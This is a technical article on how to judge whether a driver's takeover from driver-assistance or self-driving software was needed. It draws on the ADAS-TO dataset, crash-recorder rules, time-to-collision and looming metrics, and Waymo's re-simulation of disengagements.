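Wang and Zhou's dataset, ADAS-TO, includes many of the signals that Tesla's files lack. It holds 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, recorded the clips. In about a third of them the software was also driving, and in the rest the car's factory system drove. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after a disengagement, with video at 20 frames per second and other signals at up to 100 readings per second.

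The two researchers looked at takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the disengagement in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was 0.08 seconds.

In these cases, a log that contains only the automation state dates the takeover too late. It may suggest that the system disengaged before the driver acted, when in fact the driver acted first and probably caused the disengagement. A car at 30 m/s (67 mph) travels only about 2.4 metres in 0.08 seconds, so the delay hardly affects an estimate of where the takeover happened, but it matters a great deal in a dispute about whether the driver or the system ended the automated driving.

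The other 34.4% of drivers braked or steered at the moment of disengagement or after it, but this doesn't show that the system disengaged on its own. A driver who brakes a tenth of a second after the disengagement can't be reacting to it, because people take longer than that to respond. She may have pressed the cancel button while her foot was already moving to the brake. A driver who brakes two seconds after the disengagement could well be responding to a system that switched itself off.

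A lead of 0.08 seconds is also close to the smallest difference the equipment can resolve. Wang and Zhou caution that small differences depend on how the car times and processes each signal. This may not matter much over thousands of takeovers, but in a single case, two signals 0.08 seconds apart could easily appear in the wrong order.

A smaller sample of 308 disengagements shows how often the first action is clear. In each one, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, and the driver had made no input in the three seconds before the gap began to shrink.

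| What the driver's controls recorded | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Braking came first | 209 |
| Accelerator came first | 15 |
| Steering, with no pedal | 18 |
| Input only more than 2 seconds before disengagement | 54 |
| No input from 10 seconds before to 2 seconds after | 12 |

In the first three rows, which make up nearly four-fifths of the sample, the driver probably ended the automated driving. In the last row, either the driver pressed a button or the system switched itself off, and the pedal and steering records can't show which. The 54 cases with only an early input are also unclear, since a driver who touched the brake five seconds before the system switched off may not have caused it to do so.

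### Why the driver acted

Most takeovers in ADAS-TO had an ordinary explanation. Wang and Zhou first used simple rules, based on signals such as speed, steering and indicators, to flag likely turns, lane changes and stops. Reviewers then watched the full 20 seconds of video alongside the recorded signals. They attributed 4,192 clips to turning, 2,581 to changing lanes and 3,090 to stopping for a traffic light or sign, together 60% of the dataset. They set aside another 254 as odd or unclear. The final analysis included 6,206 of the remaining 6,329 clips.

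This filter is useful for studying how people brake behind other vehicles, but it doesn't separate needed takeovers from unneeded ones. Many factory systems can't respond to a red light. A driver who brakes because such a car is about to cross a busy junction on red may well have prevented a collision, yet reviewers would label the clip as a traffic-control stop and exclude it. Drivers may have made many of the takeovers that reviewers kept for comfort or out of habit.

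The labels are also less certain than the signals. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first label, the two labels agreed in 79.4% of them, so about 67 clips got a different answer. Some agreement happens by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.53, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 56% of clips.

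The audit may overstate how reliable the labels are. The research team did it internally and didn't record who had reviewed what, so some reviewers may have checked their own labels. If people with the full video and dozens of signals disagree this often about whether a driver was turning, stopping or just following, a single reviewer's opinion is weak evidence of why one driver braked. Independent reviews of the same clip would help, as would the driver's account, if she gives it before seeing the video.

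Another dataset suggests that the reason for a takeover is often missing from the recorded scene. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well machine-learning models could detect takeovers in recordings from 150 drivers, using video of the road and the driver, radar, GPS and vehicle signals. The models detected the start of a takeover largely from the driver's own pedal and steering inputs. When the researchers withheld those inputs and cut off the recordings before the driver acted, every model did little better than the base rate.

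The drivers may still have had good reasons to take over. BATON counts every switch from assisted to manual driving, so its 1,793 takeovers include ordinary ones, such as when a driver takes control because her exit is coming up. The models may also have missed cues that a person would notice. But the result is still a reason not to work backwards from the takeover, because an analyst who already knows that the driver braked can usually find something in the picture that seems to explain it.

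### Whether the system had seen the hazard

A radar or camera track is the car's running estimate of another vehicle's position and speed. It can show that the equipment had detected a truck several seconds before the driver braked. The absence of a track does not by itself prove that the system failed to detect the truck or that the takeover was needed.

ADAS-TO shows why relying on the log without the video can be a mistake. Wang and Zhou started with 5,781 takeovers at more than 3 m/s and selected the alarming ones, such as those with a very low time to collision, hard braking or unusually fast steering. Reviewers examined 749 and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those 323 (30%), the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the log, appeared there late or didn't match the logged position and speed.

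Some of these mismatches may be real detection failures. But two-thirds of the full dataset comes from factory systems, and the log doesn't show which vehicle a factory system was following. The system may have been tracking the right vehicle while the log showed a different one or none. Wang and Zhou therefore don't attribute the mismatches to any particular sensor, tracking software or controller.

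The 30% figure also shouldn't be applied to takeovers in general, because it comes from a set chosen for being dangerous. That selection may have missed some failures in which the log never contained the vehicle ahead and the driver braked gently, because the test for a low TTC needs a logged vehicle. An analyst who relies on tracks should therefore compare them with the video, especially when they suggest that the road ahead was clear.

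The planned path comes closest to showing what the system was about to do. While driving, openpilot logs its target acceleration, its planned speeds for the next few seconds and any alerts. Suppose a driver brakes for a stopped van. If the plan already included hard braking, the software had responded to the van, and the takeover may have been unnecessary. If the plan was to hold a steady speed, the software had not yet responded.

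"Not yet" matters because driving software revises its plan many times a second. A plan to continue may become a plan to stop half a second later, or a full second later if the software has a built-in delay, as Uber's did in 2018. A plan to stop may also come too late, or the car may not fully carry it out. The log is even less useful after the takeover, because the software is then planning for a car that the driver has already slowed.

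Wang and Zhou found that time to collision (TTC) often kept falling after the disengagement. TTC during that period reflects the driver's braking and the other vehicle's movement, and Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their observations don't establish how a conflict would have developed if the system had stayed on.

### Why an avoided crash may leave no record

Nearly every new car has an event data recorder (EDR), but EDRs rarely save data on successful takeovers. As NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) explains, the device continually overwrites a temporary memory. It saves the contents only after a crash or another physical event strong enough to reach a set threshold, or after a restraint such as an airbag deploys. A driver who brakes to a stop a metre from a truck will normally leave no saved record. EDR data therefore over-represent takeovers that failed.

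US rules don't require manufacturers to fit an event data recorder (EDR), but they set the minimum data that one must save if fitted. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had a compliant EDR. The recorder has to save speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on. It takes 11 readings of each, twice a second over the 5 seconds before the event. Steering is optional, and recorders that include it need only register it in steps of 5 degrees. The rules don't require recorders to save the state of any driver-assistance system. Some commenters wanted more data elements, but NHTSA said in 2024 that this was outside the scope of the rule and that it might return to driver-assistance status later.

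Five seconds of data is often too little even for crashes. A study for NHTSA found that recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of road departures. Recorders that take two readings a second can also miss a driver pressing and releasing the brake between readings. NHTSA has therefore extended the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. In 2026 it postponed the change, which will now apply to a quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031.

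Even ten readings a second are too few to show reliably whether the driver or the automated system acted first in a typical takeover, because the two actions are 0.08 seconds apart and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart. Current recorders are much worse for this, and NHTSA notes that they don't synchronise the signals they record.

| | Tesla dashcam file | ADAS-TO clip | US crash recorder, current minimum |
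|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | About 36 in the decoded clip | Up to 100 | 2 |
| Road video | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steering angle | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Driver's steering torque | No | Yes, where the car supplies it | Not required |
| Brake | On or off | Pedal signals | On or off |
| Automation state | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Tracks of other vehicles | No | Yes, with gaps | Not required |
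| Planned path | No | When openpilot is driving | Not required |
| Available without a crash | Yes | Yes | Normally no |

In Europe, UN Regulation No. 160 has required an EDR in all new types of car and van since July 2022, and in every new car and van since July 2024. By NHTSA's count, it makes 23 pre-crash data elements mandatory. For cars in China, Tesla says that its EDR records the elements in the national standard GB 39732, including brake pedal position and how fast the steering wheel turns. These elements are more detailed than the US minimum, but steering speed, like wheel angle, doesn't show whether the driver or a motor turned the wheel, because a motor can turn it as fast as a hand can.

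Regulators are also discussing a separate device that would timestamp each change between human and machine control. The engineering association IEEE has published a standard for one, and its vehicle-technology group urged NHTSA to adopt it. NHTSA declined in 2026, saying this would need its own rulemaking, but it is taking part in UN talks that may lead to a global requirement. The IEEE standard covers Levels 3 to 5, so it would not apply to a Level 2 system such as FSD (Supervised). The timestamp would also miss the driver's first action if the driver acted before the system switched off, as happened in most ADAS-TO takeovers with braking or steering.

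None of these recorder rules gives the public access to the software's planned path. An openpilot driver can look up the plan in her own log. For a factory system, the manufacturer usually holds any record of the plan, and outsiders may dispute what it shows. A Tesla owner's dashcam file may show that FSD was on when she braked, how fast she was going and roughly how close the other vehicle was, but she can't look up whether FSD was about to brake too.

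## Predicting the path the vehicle would have taken

An owner or investigator who doesn't have the software's plan can still calculate where the car was heading. They take the vehicles' positions and speeds at the moment of takeover, assume how each vehicle would have moved next, and check whether they would have touched. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the assumption is harder because driving software that works properly brakes or steers to avoid a collision.

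### Constant speed and heading

The simplest assumption is that both vehicles keep their speed and direction. If a car is a distance $d$ behind another vehicle and closing at speed $c$, then

$$TTC = \frac{d}{c}.$$

Hayward introduced this measure in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used way to judge how critical a traffic situation is.

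TTC doesn't show how hard the car would have to brake. A car braking at a constant rate $a$ closes another $c^2/2a$ metres before it matches the speed of the vehicle ahead. Setting that distance equal to the gap gives the required deceleration:

$$a_{req} = \frac{c^2}{2d}.$$

Suppose a driver takes over at 30 m/s (67 mph), 40 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds and the required deceleration is 1.25 m/s², which is gentle braking. An automated system that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 6.25 metres of that gap to match the lead car's speed. The gap takes about 3.4 seconds to shrink to 6.25 metres, so the system could have waited that long, less any delay before its brakes took full effect, and still avoided the crash.

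The two cars are on course to collide, but the takeover was needed only if the system would not have braked in time. How long the system had depends on its brakes and on what the car ahead was doing:

| Car ahead | System's braking | Latest time to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 20 m/s | 8 m/s², no delay | 3.4 s |
| Holds 20 m/s | 8 m/s², after a 0.5 s delay | 2.9 s |
| Holds 20 m/s | 3 m/s², no delay | 2.3 s |
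| Slows at 2 m/s² | 8 m/s², no delay | 2.0 s |
| Slows at 2 m/s² | 3 m/s², no delay | Already too late |

When the vehicle ahead is also slowing, its deceleration has to be added to $c^2/2d$, as Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, explain in their review of such measures. In the last row, the car therefore needs 3.25 m/s², slightly more than the system can provide. (The formula works as long as both cars are still moving when their speeds match.)

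If a driver avoids a crash by braking, there was still time to brake when she took over. The automated system has the same brakes, so unless its software limits how hard it can brake, physics alone can't show that it was too late for the system to stop the car. Physics can only show how much time the system had left to start braking. If it had 0.2 seconds and the log contains no sign that it was about to brake, the takeover was very probably needed. If it had 3.4 seconds, the calculation can't settle whether the takeover was needed.

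TTC can also miss danger. A car following 5 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite TTC, but will hit it almost at once if the car in front brakes hard.

### Turning and changing speed

*Learning Vehicle Trajectory Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates how a constant-velocity prediction goes wrong on a bend, where it continues along the tangent while the car turns. For a car travelling at 20 m/s on a bend with a radius of 200 metres, the prediction after two seconds is 4 metres too far towards the outside, which is more than the width of a typical lane. It may therefore show a car that is following its lane heading into oncoming traffic.

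Analysts can instead assume that the car keeps its present acceleration or rate of turn. *How would surround vehicles move?* (2018) finds that, on motorways, constant velocity fits most driving, constant acceleration can help in dense traffic, and constant turn rate suits lane changes. *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses a model that combines acceleration with turn rate. In the worked example, if the car ahead is slowing at 2 m/s² and the following car holds its speed, the cars would collide after 3.1 seconds instead of 4.

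A more detailed model isn't always more accurate, because it relies on quantities that are harder to measure. An error in speed produces a position error that grows in proportion to time, while an error in acceleration produces one that grows with the square of time. After five seconds, a speed error of 0.5 m/s puts the predicted position off by 2.5 metres, and an acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² puts it off by 6.25 metres. For this reason, the trajectory planner in *SANDO* (2026) estimates acceleration when tracking an obstacle but leaves it out when predicting where the obstacle will go.

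Predictions are worst where people are about to change what they are doing. *Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* (2022) found that a constant-velocity model's predictions three seconds ahead were off by an average of more than 10 feet in position and more than 11 degrees in heading. A neural network's average position error was about 1.2 feet across the prediction times tested. Westhofen and colleagues point out another weakness of TTC at intersections. Even when two paths cross, TTC is finite only if the model predicts that both vehicles will reach the crossing point at the same moment, so a small error in either speed can change the prediction from a collision to no collision.

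Errors in a predicted path can come from modelling the car's physics inaccurately or from not knowing what the car will do next. In *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) isolated the first source by giving three vehicle models the steering and speed changes that a Nissan Leaf actually made, then comparing each five-second prediction with the car's measured position. The two models that allowed for tyre slip were usually within a few decimetres. A simple geometric model did much worse in hard cornering, with an average sideways error of 2.9 metres at a lateral acceleration of about 6 m/s². The most detailed model was less accurate there than the simpler slip model, partly because its tyre data didn't quite match the conditions.

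For an ordinary takeover on a dry road, physics probably accounts for a small part of the uncertainty. Most of it comes from not knowing how the software would have steered and braked, and a better tyre model can't remove that.

### Drifting towards a barrier or an oncoming lane

When a car is drifting out of its lane, the sideways distance and speed matter more than the gap ahead. Time to line crossing (TLC) is the time until the car reaches the edge of its lane if it keeps drifting at the same rate. Wang and Zhou calculate it as

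$$TLC = \frac{w/2 - |y|}{|v_y|},$$

where $w$ is the lane's width, $y$ is the car's distance from the middle of the lane and $v_y$ is its sideways speed. This gives the time until the centre of the car reaches the line. The side of the car gets there sooner, so the version in *A Learning-Based Approach for Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2017) also includes the car's width and heading.

For example, a car 1.8 metres wide might be travelling at 30 m/s in a lane 3.6 metres wide, 0.3 metres right of centre and pointing 1 degree to the right. It drifts sideways at 0.52 m/s, so its right side reaches the lane line after 1.1 seconds and its centre after 2.9. If there is a barrier 1.2 metres beyond the line, the car hits it after 3.4 seconds. A sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² would stop the drift within 7 centimetres. A real car needs more room because it has to turn before its sideways motion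 changes, but the system still has most of the 3.4 seconds to correct the drift.

If the lane beyond the line carries oncoming traffic, crossing the line causes a collision only when another vehicle is there. Suppose the same car drifts to the left instead, and an oncoming car is travelling at 25 m/s with its side 0.9 metres from the line. The drifting car has to move 1.5 metres before the two can touch, which takes 2.9 seconds. If the oncoming car is 100 metres away, it will have passed by then. If it is 200 metres away, it arrives after 3.6 seconds, and the two collide unless somebody steers. A driver might well take over because of a car 100 metres away, although only the one 200 metres away would be in a collision.

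Small drifts are part of normal driving. *MPC-based Imitation Learning for Safe and Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) cites a 1984 finding by Godthelp and colleagues that drivers in curves keep their time to line crossing (TLC) above a minimum that varies with driving style. *Driver Behavior Analysis Using Lane Departure Detection Under Challenging Conditions* (2019) reports that lane-departure warnings based on TLC tend to give more false alarms when a car runs close to the line. A system that keeps to one side of its lane will therefore have many low TLCs and may alarm its driver often, even if it never leaves the lane.

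On a bend, an analyst can assume that the steering wheel stays fixed, rather than the heading. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) uses this assumption to calculate when a car would reach the edge of the road. The assumption is reasonable for a system that has stopped steering, but poor for a working lane-keeping system, which constantly adjusts the wheel.

### The last moment to brake or steer

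Westhofen and colleagues describe several measures of how long a driver or system can wait before acting to avoid a collision. "Time to brake" is the time left before even full braking would be too late, and "time to steer" is the equivalent for swerving. "Time to react" is the longest of these, because the collision is avoidable as long as one manoeuvre still works.

In the worked example, time to brake is 3.4 seconds. To steer around the car ahead, a car of the same width directly behind it has to move 1.8 metres sideways, which takes 0.85 seconds at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s². Time to steer is therefore about 3.15 seconds, so braking can prevent the collision until slightly later than steering can. At twice the closing speed, full braking needs 25 metres, four times as much as before, while steering needs 17 metres, only twice as much. At high closing speeds, a swerve can therefore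 prevent a collision after braking no longer can, provided the next lane is free.

Drivers don't wait anywhere near this long. Smith, Najm and Lam (2003), in *Analysis of Braking and Steering Performance in Car-Following Scenarios*, analysed test-track trials in which drivers approached a towed mock-up of the back of a car. The experimenters asked them to brake or change lanes at the last second, sometimes as they normally would and sometimes as hard as they would need to. From curves that the three researchers fitted to the median driver, we can work out when people act at a closing speed of 10 m/s:

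| Last-second action | Gap | TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal braking | 50 m | 5.0 s |
| Normal steering | 43 m | 4.3 s |
| Hard braking | 33 m | 3.3 s |
| Hard steering | 28 m | 2.8 s |
| Calculated limit, braking at 8 m/s² | 6 m | 0.6 s |

The driver in the worked example took over at 40 metres. By then, a typical driver who meant to brake normally would already have started, so the takeover was reasonable. But even a driver who waits for the hard-braking point acts about 2.6 seconds before the system runs out of time. An attentive driver will usually take over during those 2.6 seconds or earlier, so they will rarely find out whether the system would have braked.

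These drivers were on a dry track in daylight and knew they would have to act. A supervisor who isn't expecting trouble may well react later. The trials were also run at 13 and 27 m/s, both below the 30 m/s in the example.

*Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project* (Kiefer, Cassar and colleagues, 2003) examined 3,536 last-second braking trials and 790 steering trials from the same programme. At 60 mph, drivers told to wait as long as possible steered later than they braked in nearly all conditions, and the difference grew with closing speed. The study found no such difference at 30 mph. This fits the calculation above, in which braking distance grows faster than steering distance.

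They also developed models of when drivers brake hard, for use in collision warnings. Just over 15% of drivers' "normal" last-second lane changes began closer to the vehicle ahead than the point where the models predicted hard braking. An automated car that gets this close may also be about to change lanes. An analyst who assumes it could avoid a collision only by braking will overestimate how urgent the takeover was.

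### Why time-to-collision keeps falling after a takeover

In Wang and Zhou's recordings of real driving, conflicts usually continued after the driver took control, with TTC falling further. They examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of them, TTC reached a lower value in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average TTC reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

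One could take this to mean that drivers were rescuing cars from worsening conflicts, or that they were handling the takeovers badly. A falling TTC is consistent with both, but it also occurs when a driver brakes gently and has plenty of room. If $b$ is how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead, Wang and Zhou show that TTC changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,TTC}{dt} = -1 + \frac{d\,b}{c^2}.$$

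TTC rises only when $b$ is greater than $c^2/d$, where $d$ is the gap. This threshold is exactly twice the required deceleration, so a driver who brakes at between one and two times the required deceleration will avoid the collision, but TTC will still fall at first.

In the worked example, the required deceleration is 1.25 m/s², but TTC rises as soon as braking begins only if the deceleration exceeds 2.5 m/s². If the driver brakes steadily at 1.5 m/s², TTC falls from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds over the first 3.7 seconds and then recovers. The car never gets closer than 6.7 metres, so the driver braked hard enough even though TTC fell at first. We cannot infer from that fall whether the system would have braked.

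The 78.5% also depends on which takeovers Wang and Zhou counted. They chose cars that were still closing at disengagement, and for such cars the lowest TTC often comes after disengagement. Among all 3,827 takeovers with usable readings before and after, the figure was 62.5%. Most of these cars were also not close to crashing, with a median lowest TTC of 12.8 seconds before takeover and 8.7 seconds after it.

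The figure of 1.2 seconds is the lowest point of a curve averaged over many takeovers. It depends on how quickly drivers increased their braking, how their cars responded and what the vehicles ahead did. It isn't a reaction time, and an investigator can't use it to argue that a particular driver reacted too slowly.

A very low TTC is still worth investigating. In 40% of the takeovers that reviewers identified as involving a car rapidly closing on another vehicle, TTC then fell below 2 seconds. The system had less time to act in these cases than in the worked example, so a record of its planned actions is more likely to show whether the takeover prevented a collision.

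### What a typical driver would have done

Unlike the simpler predictions, a reference driver model lets the car respond to the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou fitted one to 822 takeovers in which the car followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds. The model, which Gazis, Herman and Rothery published in 1961, bases braking on *looming*: the closing speed divided by the gap, or 1/TTC. The name refers to the way an object seems to swell as we approach it. With the fitted values, braking is

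$$b = 3.21\, v^{0.74}\, d^{-0.22}\, \frac{c}{d},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, and the gap and closing speed are those of 0.34 seconds earlier. At a given speed and gap, doubling the looming doubles the braking. The formula also gives stronger braking at higher speeds and slightly stronger braking at shorter gaps.

With the delay left out, the model gives 4.4 m/s² for the worked example, more than three times the required deceleration. Wang and Zhou likewise found that drivers' peak braking was generally harder than the situation required. A driver's hard braking therefore does not show that only hard braking could have prevented a crash.

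The researchers tested the model on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it. They ran it forward from each disengagement and compared the predicted gap with the real one, first using the recorded motion of the vehicle ahead and then predicting that motion from its acceleration at disengagement:

| Time predicted | Typical error, recorded motion ahead | Typical error, predicted motion ahead |
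|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.35 m | 0.39 m |
| 3 seconds | 0.83 m | 0.99 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.34 m | 1.84 m |

These are median errors, so half the takeovers had larger ones. An error of 1.84 metres matters a great deal if the predicted gap is 1 metre, but hardly matters if the model predicts that the car will stay 15 metres behind. At one second, predicting the other vehicle's motion adds only 3 or 4 centimetres to the error, but by five seconds it adds half a metre.

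Which column to use depends on the question. To judge whether a takeover was needed, an investigator should normally use the recorded motion of the vehicle ahead, since its driver rarely reacts to a car behind. To judge whether the takeover was reasonable, the investigator should use that vehicle's predicted motion, because the person taking over couldn't know what the other driver would do next.

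In 772 of the 2,031 takeovers with a closing gap, the vehicle ahead disappeared from the recording before the conflict was over. In such cases, an analyst can consider several possible futures and add up the probabilities of those that end in a collision. Westhofen and colleagues include this approach in their review.

In the worked example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the car ahead would have held its speed and a 30% chance that it would have slowed at 2 m/s². Suppose also that the system would have braked at 8 m/s², starting 2.5 seconds after the takeover. To avoid a collision, the system had to start braking within 3.4 seconds if the car ahead held its speed, or within 2.0 seconds if that car slowed. It would have braked too late only if the car ahead slowed, so the probability that the takeover was needed is 30%. Starting half a second later or a third of a second earlier would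 not change this probability, but starting at 1.9 seconds would reduce it to zero.

A reference driver model can show that a typical attentive driver would have avoided the collision from a certain point, which helps in judging whether a system is as good as a person. It doesn't show when the software would have started braking, because the software may brake earlier than the model, later or not at all.

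### Excess looming

A reference model can also show whether the system was approaching another vehicle faster than a person would have. Wang and Zhou went back one second, let their model drive from there, and compared its looming with the automated car's. If the automated car's looming is higher, they call the difference "excess looming". Otherwise, they count the excess as zero.

In the worked example, looming is 10/40, or 0.25 per second. One second earlier the gap was 50 metres. If the model had slowed the car by 2 m/s over that second, the gap would now be 41 metres and the closing speed 8 m/s, so looming would be 0.195. The excess is 0.055 per second, which is large given that 90% of the readings in Wang and Zhou's main sample were below 0.015.

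That sample contained 1,887 approaches to a vehicle ahead, and the system disengaged within three seconds in 308 of them. For each extra 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher, after allowing for speed, closing speed and looming itself. The association remained when the researchers timed takeovers from the driver's first use of a pedal.

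A 20% increase in the odds is small in absolute terms. A disengagement followed about 1.8% of the sample's quarter-second intervals, and 20% higher odds would raise that to roughly 2.2%. The baseline is artificial because the researchers deliberately collected approaches that ended in a takeover.

Excess looming also adds little to predictions of when a driver will take over. Wang and Zhou measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random interval before a disengagement than to a random interval without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Adding excess looming to a model that already used speed and looming raised the score from 0.756 to 0.765. When they set an alarm to go off in about 5% of the approaches without a takeover, it caught 148 of the 308 disengagements, but only 90 of them at least a second ahead.

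Drivers seem to respond to looming. Safe-D (2021), a US university research centre, found that models based on looming fitted drivers' responses better than models based on a fixed reaction time. Its data came from real crashes and near-crashes and from a simulator experiment in which automation failed without warning.

But a measure that predicts when drivers will take over doesn't necessarily show when they need to. A system that always braked two seconds later than a person, but always hard enough, would produce a lot of excess looming and many takeovers without ever causing a collision. A system that failed to detect a stopped truck would look the same until it was too late to brake. Wang and Zhou's model can't distinguish the two systems. They fitted it to how people braked after taking over, and they acknowledge that their data don't show what would have happened without a takeover.

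## Re-running the automated system without the driver

A company that owns the driving software can run it in simulation instead of guessing when it would have braked. The company can place a simulated car where the real one was at the moment of takeover, let the software drive on from there, and check whether the car hits anything. Waymo used this kind of re-simulation to argue that its car in Mountain View would have avoided a collision if the test driver had not taken over.

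Engineers who test automatic emergency braking have a similar problem, because they can't observe the crash that the braking prevented. They also can't re-run the human driver, so *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) assumes that the driver would have kept the same acceleration, as an inattentive person might. After a takeover, the company can run the actual software instead of assuming what its own car would have done, but it still has to make assumptions about how everyone else on the road would have behaved.

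### How Waymo re-simulates a takeover

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the method that Waymo applied to a year of testing around Phoenix, Arizona. It has five steps:

1. The simulator receives the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data.
2. Waymo's software drives the simulated car for a few seconds.
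3. The simulator checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
4. If it does, a model of human behaviour replaces that road user's recorded path, and the simulator checks again.
5. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates how severe the impact would have been.

For the published results, Waymo re-ran the software version that was in the car at the time. Its engineers had used the 2019 disengagements to improve later versions, so testing a newer version on the same events would have overstated its performance. Waymo also runs newer versions on old takeovers, but only to check and improve the software.

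The paper explains the fourth step with a hypothetical case. An automated car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk while another car follows behind. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind never has to slow down. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing the automated car for the pedestrian, the car behind keeps its recorded speed, and the two cars overlap. The overlap doesn't mean the cars would have collided, because a real driver would probably have braked for the slowing car.

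In a *non-reactive* simulation, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the automated car does, while in a *reactive* simulation they respond to the car. Waymo starts with non-reactive replay and switches to a reactive model only for a road user that the simulated car would overlap.

In the models, people act when events depart from what they expected, for example when the car ahead brakes without warning. After a response time, the simulated person brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo calibrated the models on real crashes and near-crashes and has separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. In the published results, each model gives only one response to a given situation.

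Severity runs from S0, where Waymo expects no injury, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse.

### What the simulations found

The data cover 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020. Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In another 27 cases, an operator took over and there was no contact, but the simulation predicted one without the takeover.

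Two of the 20 real contacts happened after an operator had taken over, and the simulation predicted a moderately worse impact without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted these two by their simulated outcome, which gave 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They graded none of these contacts above S1.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
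| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hits the car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

One of the 47 contacts involved a driverless car, and the other 46 involved supervised cars. If every simulation is right, all 46 would have happened without the operators, who prevented 27 of them, or 59%.

### Which crashes an operator can prevent

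Operators seem to prevent some kinds of crash much better than others. In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in eight of them the Waymo was stopped. An operator waiting at a red light can do almost nothing about a driver who fails to stop behind her.

Angled collisions are different because the danger usually comes from ahead or the side, where the operator is looking. She can brake as soon as a car edges out of a side road, before it is clear whether its driver will stop. Fourteen of the 15 angled contacts happened only in simulation.

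The actual contacts therefore give a misleading picture of how the cars would have crashed without supervision. Angled collisions make up only one of the 18 actual contacts, but 15 of the 47 actual and simulated contacts combined. Someone who read only the reports of actual contacts would think that Waymo's main problem was being hit from behind. Angled collisions are also more often fatal than rear-end collisions. On urban American roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, they account for 27% of collisions and 24% of fatal ones, while rear-end collisions account for 34% and 5%.

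The eight most severe events were those in which an airbag deployed or probably would have, and five of them were simulated. In the worst event, an oncoming driver turned left across the Waymo's path. The software braked fully, but the car slowed by only 12 mph before the impact.

A predicted collision doesn't necessarily mean that the software made a mistake. In one case, a car came towards a Waymo in the Waymo's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver, who seemed badly impaired or tired, would have kept going. On that assumption, the takeover was needed even though the software would have stopped the car.

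Waymo attributes nearly all 47 contacts at least partly to errors by other people, but its software might still have been able to avoid some of them. In four simulated events, another car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was indicating and slowing for a right turn. The software turned anyway, and the cars collided. Passing there was unwise, but a careful driver in the Waymo's position might have noticed the other car and waited.

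The simulations produced no collisions with fixed objects and no cases of the car leaving the road. This result is more reliable than most of the others because fixed objects don't react to a car, so Waymo didn't need a model of human behaviour to obtain it.

### What the 99.9% figure means

Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. This figure covers every switch out of automated driving, and they say only a tiny fraction of these were for safety, so it doesn't show that operators who took over to avoid danger were almost always wrong.

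If the percentage describes the same 6.1 million miles, the 29 simulated contacts imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. The paper doesn't report how many were for safety. If about 290 of them (1%) were, the simulations predicted a contact in roughly one in ten of those takeovers.

Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, had earlier published results for safety-related takeovers alone. Robohub's *Google’s detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) quotes figures from Chris Urmson, the project's head of engineering. Between late 2014 and November 2015, Google's test drivers took over 69 times for safety reasons, and its simulations predicted that 13 of these cases (19%) would have led to a contact without the takeover. Two of the 13 contacts were with traffic cones, and Urmson attributed three others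 to other drivers' recklessness.

Both percentages roughly estimate the probability of necessity, but for very different groups of takeovers. Google's 19% is the better guide to how often a worried test driver was right, at least for its cars in 2015.

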